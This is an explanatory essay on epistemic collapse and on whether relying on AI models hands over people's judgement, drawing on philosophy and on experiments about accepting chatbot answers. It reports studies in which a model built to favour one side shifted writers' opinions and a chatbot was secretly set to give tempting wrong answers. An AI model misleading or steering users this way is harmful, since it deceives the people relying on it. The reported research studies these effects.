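# Epistemic collapse and the transfer of epistemic agency from humans to AI models

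## The argument and the ideas it uses

Epistemic collapse is the loss of diversity in knowledge, reasoning or interpretation across a society, which narrows its collective understanding. Some researchers worry that AI models could contribute to it, even if their answers are mostly good. People would habitually accept a model's answer where they used to form their own view. Because so many people use the same few models, their views and reasoning would become more alike.

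Suppose a town council asks residents what they think of a plan to close the high street to cars. One resident with no settled opinion asks a chatbot for a paragraph. It writes a courteous one that favours the plan and mentions deliveries, and she changes a couple of words and sends it. The paragraph is sensible and saves her half an hour. A week later, a neighbour asks what she thinks about the street and she says she is for closing it to cars, though it is hard to say when she decided that.

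### Epistemic agency and good-enough acceptance

She may have given up epistemic agency, a person's active part in forming, checking and revising their own beliefs. Much chatbot use doesn't affect it. If she had worked out her view first and then had the chatbot fix her grammar, that would be cognitive offloading, which means giving a tool part of a mental task while keeping control of the reasoning. In a transfer of epistemic agency, the model's output determines what the person believes, and the person no longer evaluates it. *AI as Part of Self* (2026), a position paper on AI as an extension of the mind, draws the line at judging authority. On that view, someone who relies on a chatbot to judge which sources deserve belief has handed over more than the work of remembering.

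Handing over epistemic agency need not be a mistake. Beisbart (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that many people are now used to asking chatbots questions, and asks whether they are justified in basing beliefs on the replies. If they are, the resident would hold a justified belief that she had almost no part in reaching. The argument about collapse concerns that loss of agency, which can occur even when the belief is justified.

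Good-enough acceptance means taking the first output that meets one's minimum standard, as she did with the first paragraph. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described the general pattern, which he called satisficing, in his 1978 Nobel lecture. A person who has to search for options decides how good an option to hope for (an aspiration level) and stops searching at the first one that reaches it. Simon offered this as a replacement for the textbook account, in which a person knows every option, foresees every consequence and picks the best. Real people can't do that, and satisficing explained how they are still able to choose.

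Satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, is not bad in itself. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of research and found that how well it works depends on the situation. When a person knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in a lottery, satisficing typically does worse than calculating the best choice. When nobody can list in advance what might happen, as in planning a picnic (an example they take from the statistician Leonard Savage), it can beat far more complex strategies. Most of what people ask chatbots seems closer to this second kind of situation.

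The theory still bears on chatbots, because people often set a separate standard for each attribute of what they are choosing. A house buyer has one for price, another for floor space and another for location. Someone reading a chatbot's draft can quickly check its length, its tone and whether it sounds roughly like her. She can't tell whether its facts are right, or whether the other side has a better argument, without doing the work she hoped to skip. Her standards will therefore tend to cover the qualities that are easy to check. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they have an answer without having judged anything.

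Simon also noted that aspiration levels rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. People who get used to good answers might therefore start asking for evidence and counterarguments, or they might only expect more polish, and the theory doesn't settle which.

### The case made by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani

Three researchers at the University of Southern California, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), give the main statement of the argument in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They draw on linguistics, psychology and computer science. They argue that groups need cognitive diversity, meaning variation between people in language, perspective and ways of reasoning, to solve problems and adapt. They cite John Stuart Mill, who thought that a person can come close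 to knowing the whole of a subject only by hearing from people of every variety of opinion.

The article's glossary gives its own definition of epistemic collapse as a loss of diversity, but doesn't specify how much diversity must be lost. A society in which everyone reasons identically would plainly qualify, but it is unclear whether one whose members have become, say, a tenth more alike would.

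Their explanation begins with how a language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers get useful probabilities by training the model on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well how real texts continue. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on human raters' preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

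Something beyond next-token prediction must explain why language models favour common patterns. In a preprint of *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) attribute the effect partly to next-token prediction itself, because it favours high-probability continuations. But suppose 70 of every 100 training texts on some question take one side and 30 take the other. A model that had learned those proportions perfectly, and drew its answers at random from them, would still give the minority answer 30 times in 100. The published article cites broader causes, namely biased data and a training process that smooths over minority patterns.

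The 70 and 30 may misstate what people think, since the training data overrepresent dominant languages and ideologies. Preference training can then increase the imbalance. If seven raters in ten prefer one answer, tuning the model for approval pushes it towards giving that answer every time. Sourati and colleagues add that the resulting answers lie near the norms of English-speaking, well-off people in the Global North. They also report that making a model's output more random, the obvious remedy, does not remove the uniformity.

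Some uniformity is harmless or even beneficial. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a study of how models narrow the range of topics, points out that training should make outputs more accurate and less toxic, and that both improvements shrink the set of likely answers. Uniform answers are fine for a question like the boiling point of water, but they become a problem on questions where informed people disagree.

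Sourati and colleagues trace the effect in language, perspective and reasoning. For language, they cite research in which models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. The polished texts became more similar in complexity, and it became harder to predict the author's politics, personality, gender or age. They concede that this might protect privacy, but note that polishing could also erase early signs of Alzheimer's disease, which show up in a person's grammar and spelling.

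On perspective, they describe tests in which researchers put questions from a large values survey and a moral questionnaire to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, a thousand times. Its answers varied substantially less than people's did and were closest to those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The model is now old, but a bigger limitation is that the result concerns the model and not the people who use it. The evidence of influence on people comes from an experiment in which participants wrote about social media with the help of a model that researchers had built to favour one side. Participants tended to echo the model's stance, and a later survey showed a shift in their own opinions.

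Reasoning is the most ambitious of their subjects. People do reason differently. Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by shared habitat or interdependence, while European-American children tend to group them by biological kind. The authors fear that models will spread one style, explicit step-by-step inference, at the expense of more intuitive ones. In one task, GPT-4o had to learn labels for vehicles, most of which followed a simple sorting rule while a few broke it. Asking it to reason step by step made it four times slower to learn the right labels, because it kept generalizing from the regular cases. This result shows that relying on a single style has weaknesses, but it isn't evidence that people are adopting that style.

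A uniform model makes people uniform only if they adopt what it gives them, so much of the article's argument depends on one sentence. The authors write that users often defer to the continuations a model suggests and choose ones that seem "good enough" instead of writing their own, "which gradually shifts agency from the user to the model". Their only citation for this is a co-writing experiment from 2023. A gradual shift happens over time, but the authors say in their list of outstanding questions that the field lacks longitudinal studies of how sustained reliance changes memory and reasoning.

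They also describe a feedback loop. Models tend to produce common patterns, and people use the outputs in their own writing and thinking. That writing becomes part of public discourse, and later part of the data on which developers train the next models. The preprint compares this to an echo chamber, except that a system everyone shares might prevent even the variety that a small, closed group generates from its members' separate lives. The loop would also affect people who never use a chatbot. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a news piece from the authors' university, quotes Sourati as saying that if many people around him spoke and thought in a certain way, he would feel pressure to do the same, because their way would seem more credible.

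The authors acknowledge that diversity has drawbacks. Too much of it makes it harder for people to coordinate and understand one another, and a standard language can reduce bias against speakers of nonstandard dialects. They don't say how much diversity would be best, and perhaps nobody could. So a measured fall in variation, usually called homogenization, isn't by itself evidence of harm.

### Writing, books and search engines

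People have long worried about tools for thought. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who recommends writing to King Thamus as an elixir of memory and wisdom. Thamus expects the reverse, because people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, and by reading many things without instruction they will seem to know a great deal while knowing very little. Socrates adds that a reader who asks what a text means can only get the same words back.

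Socrates' own complaint, that writing can't answer questions, mostly doesn't apply to chatbots, because they do answer. The king's complaint, that writing gives people the appearance of wisdom without the reality, applies fairly well, since the resident with her paragraph about the high street appears to have a considered opinion. But the king's complaint also applied to books, and societies with books did not stop thinking. Anyone who believes that language models are more dangerous than books has to explain what is different about them.

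Sourati and colleagues argue that language models differ from schools, books and search engines, which mostly pass on knowledge or teach frameworks that people must then absorb and apply for themselves. Each reader fits the material to what they already know, so one book can lead to many different ways of thinking. A language model provides finished reasoning, already in words, which the user doesn't have to absorb. Scale is another difference, since a few models now write for hundreds of millions of people. *AI as Part of Self* draws a similar contrast with search engines, which showed people a ranked list of competing sources and so encouraged them to compare. A chatbot searches, evaluates and summarizes in one step, out of the user's sight.

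The contrast between books and language models is a fair description of lazy use but a less convincing one of the technology. A pupil can copy out an encyclopedia entry without learning anything, and a chatbot user can ask for the strongest opposing case and argue with it at length. Language models differ from books in how easy they make it to use material without absorbing it, and how many people do this is an empirical question.

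According to the paper, global communication technologies were already reducing linguistic and cognitive variation before AI. Anyone who finds that people have become more alike in recent years therefore has to separate AI's effect from the decline already under way.

### The other meaning of epistemic collapse

Many writers use "epistemic collapse" to mean something close to the opposite, a society's loss of the ability to agree on facts. Higgins and Martin (2025) use it this way in *Verification, deliberation, accountability*, a report for the think tank Demos. They are concerned about a democracy whose citizens can no longer establish what is true, see that their voices matter or hold power to account. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes how AI might produce such a condition. If anyone can generate convincing documents and video, each side of a dispute can point to credible-looking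 evidence for its own version of events, and argument will not settle the dispute. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also warns of a collapse in the collective ability to form accurate shared beliefs.

Confusing the two senses of "collapse" leads to bad inferences. A survey that found people's opinions converging would count as evidence for collapse if the word means lost diversity, but against it if the word means lost agreement. From here on, "collapse" means lost diversity.

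The two can still happen together. The total variation in a population is the variation within its groups plus the variation between them. *Narrowing the Horizon* raises the possibility that personalized AI systems will enclose people in echo chambers even narrower than the models' general range. Members of each group would then become more alike while the groups moved apart, and a study that measured only total variation could miss both changes.

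### The argument in five steps

The argument has five steps.

1. People accept AI outputs that are good enough.
2. In doing so they hand over judgement, and not only labour.
3. The handover grows with use.
4. Because many people use a few similar models, thought, political views and moral values are affected across the society.
5. The society then reasons worse and recovers with difficulty.

Step 1 is the easiest to believe and the least alarming, since people satisfice about nearly everything. The claim about agency depends on steps 2 and 3. In Simon's account of employment, an employee lets the employer decide what she does within some zone of indifference or acceptance. A secretary, for example, doesn't much mind which letter she types. Someone who lets a chatbot choose the wording of a thank-you note is inside a similar zone. Step 2 requires the zone to include matters of opinion, where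 a person ought to mind, and step 3 requires it to widen with habit.

Step 4 doesn't strictly depend on the earlier steps. Users who check every line might still grow alike if they all start from similar drafts, and people who hand over their judgement completely could stay as varied as ever if their models differed enough. So the argument needs the premise about a few similar models, and evidence about how people use chatbots can't by itself show that a society is becoming less varied.

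The part of step 4 about moral values goes beyond what Sourati and colleagues set out to show. Shared moral values are values that members of a society hold in common and can justify to one another. The worry has to be about justification, because people who absorbed the same values from the same models would seem to have more in common, not less. They would agree without having worked anything out together, and might not be able to explain to one another why.

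Step 5 claims that a society that loses variety reasons worse and has difficulty recovering. The first claim is about groups, and it won't hold for every loss of variety, because diversity also has drawbacks. The second claim depends on something that keeps the society from going back. The feedback loop through training data is one candidate, and formal models of knowledge collapse, a progressive narrowing of the knowledge a society can draw on, explore others. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) sketches another, in which people come to depend completely on AI agents in fields that have become largely incomprehensible to them. If the society then wanted to return to its own judgement, it might have few people left who could exercise it.

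## Deciding whether reliance on AI hands over epistemic agency

Step 2 is the claim that people who accept good-enough answers hand over judgement as well as labour. Experiments can measure how often people accept a wrong answer, but not whether accepting an answer is a loss of agency. People have always taken most of their beliefs from others, and few would say that a patient who trusts her doctor has stopped thinking. Step 2 is therefore meaningful only if handing over judgement to AI differs from ordinary trust.

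### Whether people control their beliefs at all

Agency over an action usually means that a person could have chosen otherwise, but people don't seem to choose their beliefs in this way. Someone who looks out at heavy rain can't decide to believe that it is dry, even for a large reward. Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people have voluntary control over their beliefs. If it is false, people may have had no epistemic agency to hand over to AI.

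Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, leaves that debate open. He observes that people can, to some extent, step back and reflect on their beliefs, and that most people want an active part in acquiring them. He calls his position "medium voluntarist", meaning that what a person believes depends partly on her will and partly on her surroundings. That seems to be enough for step 2. The person at the window chose to look, even though she can't choose her belief about the rain. People control what they look up, whom they ask and whether they check the reply, and a chatbot can take over all three.

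Coeckelbergh develops his view through a case borrowed from another philosopher. Claire grew up in a racist environment and believes that white people like her are superior to others. She later learns that no scientific evidence supports this and wants to stop believing it. AI could make that harder in three ways. A propagandist could use it to profile her and send her racist material. Social media algorithms could surround her with people who share the belief, without anyone intending it. And AI could make statistics so easy to get that they crowd out other kinds of knowledge. If Claire keeps seeing a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, she may take it as support for her belief, although the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

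Claire remains free to change her mind in all three situations, but keeping her belief takes less effort than revising it. Coeckelbergh compares these situations to nudges, such as a supermarket displaying organic food prominently without removing other products. On this account, a person can lose some of her agency in practice while keeping her full capacity for it.

The case fits social media better than chatbots. Claire wants to change her belief and her surroundings make that difficult, whereas the resident who sent the council a chatbot's paragraph about the high street wasn't trying to revise anything. A chatbot might even help Claire, since she could ask it why the correlation exists and quickly read about discrimination and inherited wealth. Whether AI makes it harder or easier to change one's mind probably depends on the system and on what people ask it, and Coeckelbergh doesn't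 show which effect is larger.

### Letting a model judge the sources

*AI as Part of Self*, by Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, draws the line at judging authority, which is closer to how people use chatbots. It bases this line on source monitoring, the psychologists' term for keeping track of where information came from, including who said something and whether one saw it, inferred it or only heard it suggested. A person who remembers that a claim came from an advertisement can discount it. Someone who stores telephone numbers in her phone keeps this ability. But if a chatbot merges twenty sources, including an advertisement, into one answer without identifying them, she can't discount the advertisement because she doesn't know it is there. The paper predicts that such a user will keep an illusion of understanding, since there is always an explanation to read, but lose the ability to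 audit it. It calls this a transfer of epistemic agency.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) explains why people might stop checking what AI tells them by comparing a chatbot with a washing machine that uses AI to predict when its cycle will end. Both produce a kind of testimony, but the washing machine's owner simply takes the prediction into account when planning her afternoon. A chatbot's conversational language encourages people to attribute a mind to it, and they then tend to rely on the text itself instead of verifying the facts.

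Gutoreva and her co-authors concede that nobody has directly validated their framework and that how to measure the transfer of epistemic authority remains an open problem. They suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI system have become coupled by how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. This would be a poor measure of lost agency, because people who carefully check a good model's answers will usually agree with them, as will people who never check.

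### The case for trusting what one can't check

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives a reason to doubt that anything is wrong with such reliance. He begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that most people's beliefs are based instead on good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for them. The layperson hasn't done the research, might never be able to, and may not understand the expert's evidence.

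Hardwig still considers B's belief rational. If it weren't, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, since nobody can keep up with the evidence. He also thinks B would do worse by insisting on independence, because B's own inquiries would be cruder than A's. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Experts depend on one another in the same way. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He suggests that only the community as a whole may know the result.

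If A is a chatbot, step 2 can seem to object to something people ordinarily do. Someone who asks a good model whether two medicines interact will probably get a better answer than she could work out alone, and by Hardwig's reasoning she would be foolish to prefer her own.

But Hardwig's argument requires B to have good reasons for trusting A. These reasons don't add to the evidence for the belief itself, so a chain of trust, however long, has to end with someone who has that evidence. When a chatbot correctly reports a clinical trial, the chain runs through the chatbot to the researchers. If it invents a trial, the chain leads to no one with evidence, but the answer may look the same to B. Hardwig also allows laypeople to refuse to defer, for example because an expert has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. People have some practice at spotting this in a doctor or a mechanic,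 but to spot it in a chatbot they would need to know something about the company that trained it.

Users also choose how far to defer to AI. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities and asks what a user should then do with her own reasons. She could replace them with the system's output, but Lange prefers that she add the output to her total evidence, where it may weigh heavily. Suppose an AI system tells a patient that a drug is safe for her, but she remembers reacting badly to it. She would set the memory aside on the first view and still count it as evidence on the second. Lange thinks that replacing one's own reasons has known dangers even with human experts, and that these are worse with AI because the systems are opaque and give few signs when they fail. Adding the output to her other evidence keeps the user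 involved, though Lange admits that this is demanding in practice.

### Whether the tool is part of the person

A more radical defence of the chatbot user is that she hasn't handed her judgement to anything outside herself. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagine a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. By the same reasoning, a chatbot might be part of its user's mind.

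"The Extended Mind" argues that a notebook can be part of the mind of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on it as his memory. The paper lists four features that make his case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically endorses what he finds, and each entry is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. A devoted chatbot user could meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, because the chatbot composes answers that she has never seen before.

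Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief needs the fourth feature. Without it, though, Otto's habit of endorsing whatever he reads would do much to make a stranger's entries his own beliefs. They ask what Otto believes if someone tampers with the notebook, but don't answer. Chatbot users face a similar question whenever a developer updates a model, usually for good reasons, and its answers change.

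Even if a chatbot can be part of a person's mind, step 2 could still be true. People hold many beliefs that they absorbed from parents or advertisements and never examined. These beliefs are theirs, but they had little part in forming them. Clark and Chalmers's theory is about where beliefs are located, while epistemic agency concerns what a person did to reach a belief and what she can do about it now.

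### Reliable beliefs and understood beliefs

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) agrees that nobody can check most of what they believe, but still has a concern, which depends on a distinction between two kinds of justification. According to reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. Reflective justification requires the believer to understand the reasons for the belief. A builder who uses Pythagoras' theorem because it is in the manual has a reliable belief, but would have to follow the proof to see why the theorem must be true.

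Hila proposes that people should understand the reasons in the fields where they have responsibility and keep assessing the reliability of their sources everywhere else. This doesn't require everyone to follow every proof. A commuter may trust the engineers who designed a bridge, and those engineers rely on equations that other people derived, but the engineers may not take the design itself on trust.

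Hila describes two kinds of threat to this arrangement. Local epistemic threats arise when individuals outsource learning, understanding and reasoning to language models, so that reliable outputs replace their own reflective practices. Global epistemic threats arise when this outsourcing happens at scale and erodes the justification for a society's knowledge as a whole.

Hardwig's chains of trust help explain how one leads to the other. If the commuter trusts the engineer, the engineer trusts a model, and the model learned from earlier engineers, the chain still ends with people who had the evidence. But those people may have retired or died, and perhaps nobody now involved could tell whether their reasons hold for a new kind of bridge.

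The models' reliability is part of the problem, because an unreliable chatbot would give people a reason to keep up their skills. Hila allows that the process might correct itself, since people would have an incentive to reason for themselves again if reliable knowledge stopped growing.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc also argue that Epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate, because the harm lies in bypassing evaluation. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much. They argue that calling trust excessive assumes the source could in principle deserve trust, whereas a language model has no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs.

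That last step seems too strong. A thermometer has no beliefs, but people can still have good grounds for trusting it, such as having compared it with others. The paper also treats Epistemia as a product of how the models work, when much depends on the user. Some people look for the source of a fluent answer, while others accept it without checking. The paper is more persuasive about why people don't check. They ordinarily take fluency and confidence as signs that a speaker knows the subject, and a language model can produce both whether or not its answer is right.

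### Whether a transfer needs a recipient

The word "transfer" suggests that someone receives what the user gives up. If models hold no beliefs, it is hard to see how they could receive a person's agency over her own beliefs.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal and colleagues at Google, defines an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can autonomously pursue epistemic goals without sustained human input and that actively shapes the epistemic environment around it. Epistemic goals include acquiring information and avoiding error. Under this definition, AI models might receive some epistemic agency from the people who rely on them. A chatbot that only answers questions wouldn't clearly qualify, but a system assigned to follow the research on a disease and keep an online encyclopedia up to date might.

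This definition concerns what a system does and leaves open whether it believes anything. The paper distinguishes a narrow sense of epistemic agency, reflecting on and changing one's own beliefs, from a broad sense that includes changing what a community knows or how it weighs evidence. It treats whether AI has the narrow kind as disputed and holds that AI's effects matter more for ethics and safety. This view is compatible with the claim that models hold no beliefs, since a system without beliefs could still influence what millions of people think.

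Step 2 concerns the narrow kind of epistemic agency, which a person can lose without anything else gaining it. If someone settles every hard choice by tossing a coin, the outcome depends on something outside her and nobody weighs the options. Likewise, in a transfer of epistemic agency, the person stops evaluating claims herself, whether or not some models evaluate them in a sense that matters.

Developers choose a model's training data and decide which answers to reward, so they may gain some control over what users believe, even if they don't want it. Coeckelbergh similarly observes that some people in the technology industry have more power than most to shape their own beliefs and other people's.

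### Four questions to ask about a belief

The arguments so far suggest four questions to ask about someone who has relied on an AI model for a belief.

1. Did the person choose what to delegate?
2. Can they give grounds for trusting the source?
3. Would they notice an error?
4. Can they revise the belief?

Question 1 reflects Hardwig's remark that he chooses where to establish his intellectual autonomy. A person can delegate a whole subject without thinking about it each time, but she should be able to recognize the arrangement as her own decision. Question 2 combines Hila's duty to assess one's sources with Hardwig's condition that B have good reasons for trusting A. Those reasons needn't concern the content of the belief; a record of correct answers to similar questions would be enough.

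A person can notice an error without expertise, as long as something in her situation would reveal it. A heart patient couldn't spot a cardiologist's subtle mistake herself, but she might hear about it from a second doctor. In question 4, revising a belief has to mean revising it in response to reasons, because someone who changes her mind whenever the chatbot gives a different answer is still letting the chatbot determine what she believes.

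None of the questions is about whether the person understands the evidence, because nearly everyone would fail that test for nearly all their beliefs. The answers come in degrees, and there is no obvious point at which agency is lost. Answering "no" to both questions 2 and 3 seems most worrying, because whether the person ends up with a true belief then depends entirely on the model.

Suppose three siblings find out that their father, who has cancer, is reading about laetrile, a substance that people have promoted as a cancer treatment but that doesn't cure cancer. (Hardwig uses laetrile as an example.) Each sibling asks the same chatbot, which replies that laetrile doesn't work, and each believes the answer.

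Ruth used the chatbot to find the studies. She opened two, understood the summaries and confirmed that both studies tested what the chatbot said they did. She passes all four questions, and nobody worries about this kind of offloading.

Daniel didn't open any studies and wouldn't have understood them. He uses the chatbot for medical questions because a pharmacist he knows has compared its answers with her reference books and found them sound. He also plans to ask his father's oncologist about laetrile the following week, and he would believe her over the chatbot if they disagreed. Like Hardwig's layperson, Daniel has handed over nearly all of the work and has no evidence about laetrile, but he has grounds for his trust and a way to find out if he is wrong.

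Mira had asked a general question about her father's illness, and the remark about laetrile came in the fourth paragraph of the chatbot's reply. She never decided to let the chatbot settle the question. If someone asked why she trusts it, she would say that it is usually right. That is true of the recipes and emails she uses it for, and may or may not be true of oncology. She can repeat its explanation fluently. She does not plan to mention it to anyone who would know better, and if the chatbot gave the opposite answer tomorrow, she would believe that instead.

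The siblings hold the same true belief, so a survey of their opinions or a test of their medical knowledge would show no difference between them. They would differ if the chatbot had said laetrile works. Ruth would have found that the studies didn't support the claim, and Daniel would have heard otherwise from the oncologist, but Mira would have believed it and might have told her father. For the same reason, experiments on cognitive surrender need to include wrong answers from the AI as well as right ones.

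Mira isn't necessarily being foolish. If the chatbot is very good, she will be right about as often as her brother and sister and will save more time than either. Step 2 describes her case, but whether it does any harm is a separate question.

### A proof that almost nobody understands

Mira could have learned more about laetrile if she had tried, but in mathematics people now accept a result from AI that even specialists can't yet follow. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If it is true, all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected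 value.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code, but no paper setting out the argument. He released the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. A written version would be about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

The next day the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relates their checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted shortly before: whether the formal statement matched the informal one, whether the code compiled, whether it proved the stated theorem, and whether it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. The checks establish that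 the hypothesis is true but don't explain why.

By Hila's standard, mathematicians' belief in the Riemann hypothesis is reliable but not reflective. In *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (2026), a post on Springer Nature's Research Communities site, Hila calls such proofs the clearest case of knowledge that people no longer need to understand to use. Hila's earlier paper claimed that language models only transmit what people have already reasoned through, but these proofs go further, since nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

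The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs, and they can say that Alpöge's code doesn't provide it. But their objection gives no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

The mathematicians do well on the four questions about delegation. They chose to let a computer check millions of steps that no person could check reliably. They can explain why they trust the result, probably in more detail than they could explain their trust in a human referee. An invalid step should make the check fail, and if someone found a bug in the kernel, they could fix it and rerun the check.

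Hardwig's account fits this case less well. His 99 physicists presumably understood every part of their experiment between them, but there may be parts of this proof that no person has ever understood. The chain of trust would then end in a computation rather than a person who has the evidence. This seems harmless, because Hardwig wanted the chain to end in a person only because appeals to authority can't establish a truth by themselves, and anyone with the code and a suitable computer can repeat the computation.

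So people can keep their epistemic agency without understanding the evidence, at least when they have a check this good. Hardly anything else that people ask AI models can be checked this well. For example, no program can certify that a town should close its high street to cars.

The check also leaves some work to people. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on overseeing AI with formal methods, argues that a person needn't keep every line of a generated proof in mind but must understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. These are far shorter than the proof, and they determine what it proves. If mathematicians let a model write them too, and looked only at whether the check had passed, they could be sure that the code proved something without knowing what it proved.

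## Measuring whether people accept AI answers without judging them

Step 1 is the claim that people accept AI outputs that are good enough, and step 3 is the claim that they hand over more judgement the more they use AI. Researchers can easily count how often people accept an answer, but the count doesn't show who checked the answer first. Step 3 is harder to test because it is about how the same people change over months or years.

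### The experiment behind the "good enough" claim

Dang, Goller and colleagues (2023), in *Choice Over Control*, ran the co-writing experiment that Sourati and colleagues cite. They asked 129 crowd workers to write five short texts each. Participants spent about five minutes on each text and used a different editor every time. One editor offered no suggestions. In the other four, writers could press a key to have GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggest ways to continue the text. These editors showed either one suggestion or three, with or without a box for typing an instruction such as "suggest a cocktail".

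Participants accepted a suggestion in 64% of the episodes in which they asked for one. When they could write instructions, they did so in only about one request in five, and the instructions averaged two or three words. They accepted more often with three suggestions to choose from (74%) than with one (55%), and they also felt more in control with three. This makes it harder to read acceptance as a sign of lost agency, although people can feel in control when they aren't.

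Dang and colleagues suggest satisficing, or settling for "good enough", as only one possible reason why participants wrote so few instructions. It is also easier to recognize a suitable phrase than to think up an instruction, and some participants may just have wanted to finish. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Accepting a suggestion also had little to do with belief, because half of the topics were prompts for fiction. Several participants wrote about aliens kidnapping Matt Damon, and one of them asked GPT-3 to name the aliens' planet and ended up with "Xenon".

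The experiment also could not show agency shifting gradually from user to model, though Sourati and colleagues cite it for this. Each participant used each editor once, and Dang and colleagues varied the order of the editors so that the effects of practice would cancel out. This is a good way to compare editors, but it would also cancel out any habit that formed along the way. Dang and colleagues call for studies of long-term use.

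A longer study of the same kind would also have to separate changes in the user from changes in the model. If someone accepts 60% of a model's suggestions this year and 80% next year, she may have become less careful, or the model may have improved. To tell these apart, a researcher has to know which suggestions deserved to be accepted.

### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, dealt with this by deciding in advance when the AI would be right. They tested for cognitive surrender, meaning adopting an AI answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, and used puzzles from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more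 than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 121 people attempted seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could use a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The chatbot group's averages include the puzzles, a little under half, on which participants never opened the chat.

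When participants opened the AI assistant, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. We can't tell from the first figure alone whether they checked the answers, because careful checkers would also accept most correct ones. The gap between the two figures would be 100 points if people checked perfectly and zero if they never checked. The actual gap of 13 points suggests that these participants did some checking, but not much.

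Shaw and Nave count every wrong chatbot answer that a participant followed as cognitive surrender, which gives a rate of 73% across the three experiments. This probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were always the tempting ones and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. A participant who had already thought of the same wrong answer before reading it in the chat would still count as having surrendered.

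Comparing the groups gives a better estimate. In the first experiment, access to a chatbot that was wrong lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and participants opened the chat on 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when participants didn't open it, then consulting a wrong chatbot led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations (14.3 divided by 0.528), which is much lower than 73 but still a lot.

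The chatbot also made people more confident. Average confidence was 65% among those working alone and 77% among those with access to the chatbot, even though half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident than the others.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, which cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same time limit, people who opened the chat at least twice got 71.3% right when the chatbot was correct, more than making up for the lost time, but only 12.1% right when it was wrong.

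In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both the rewards and the feedback, it isn't clear which helped.

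### When a fallible chatbot is worth consulting

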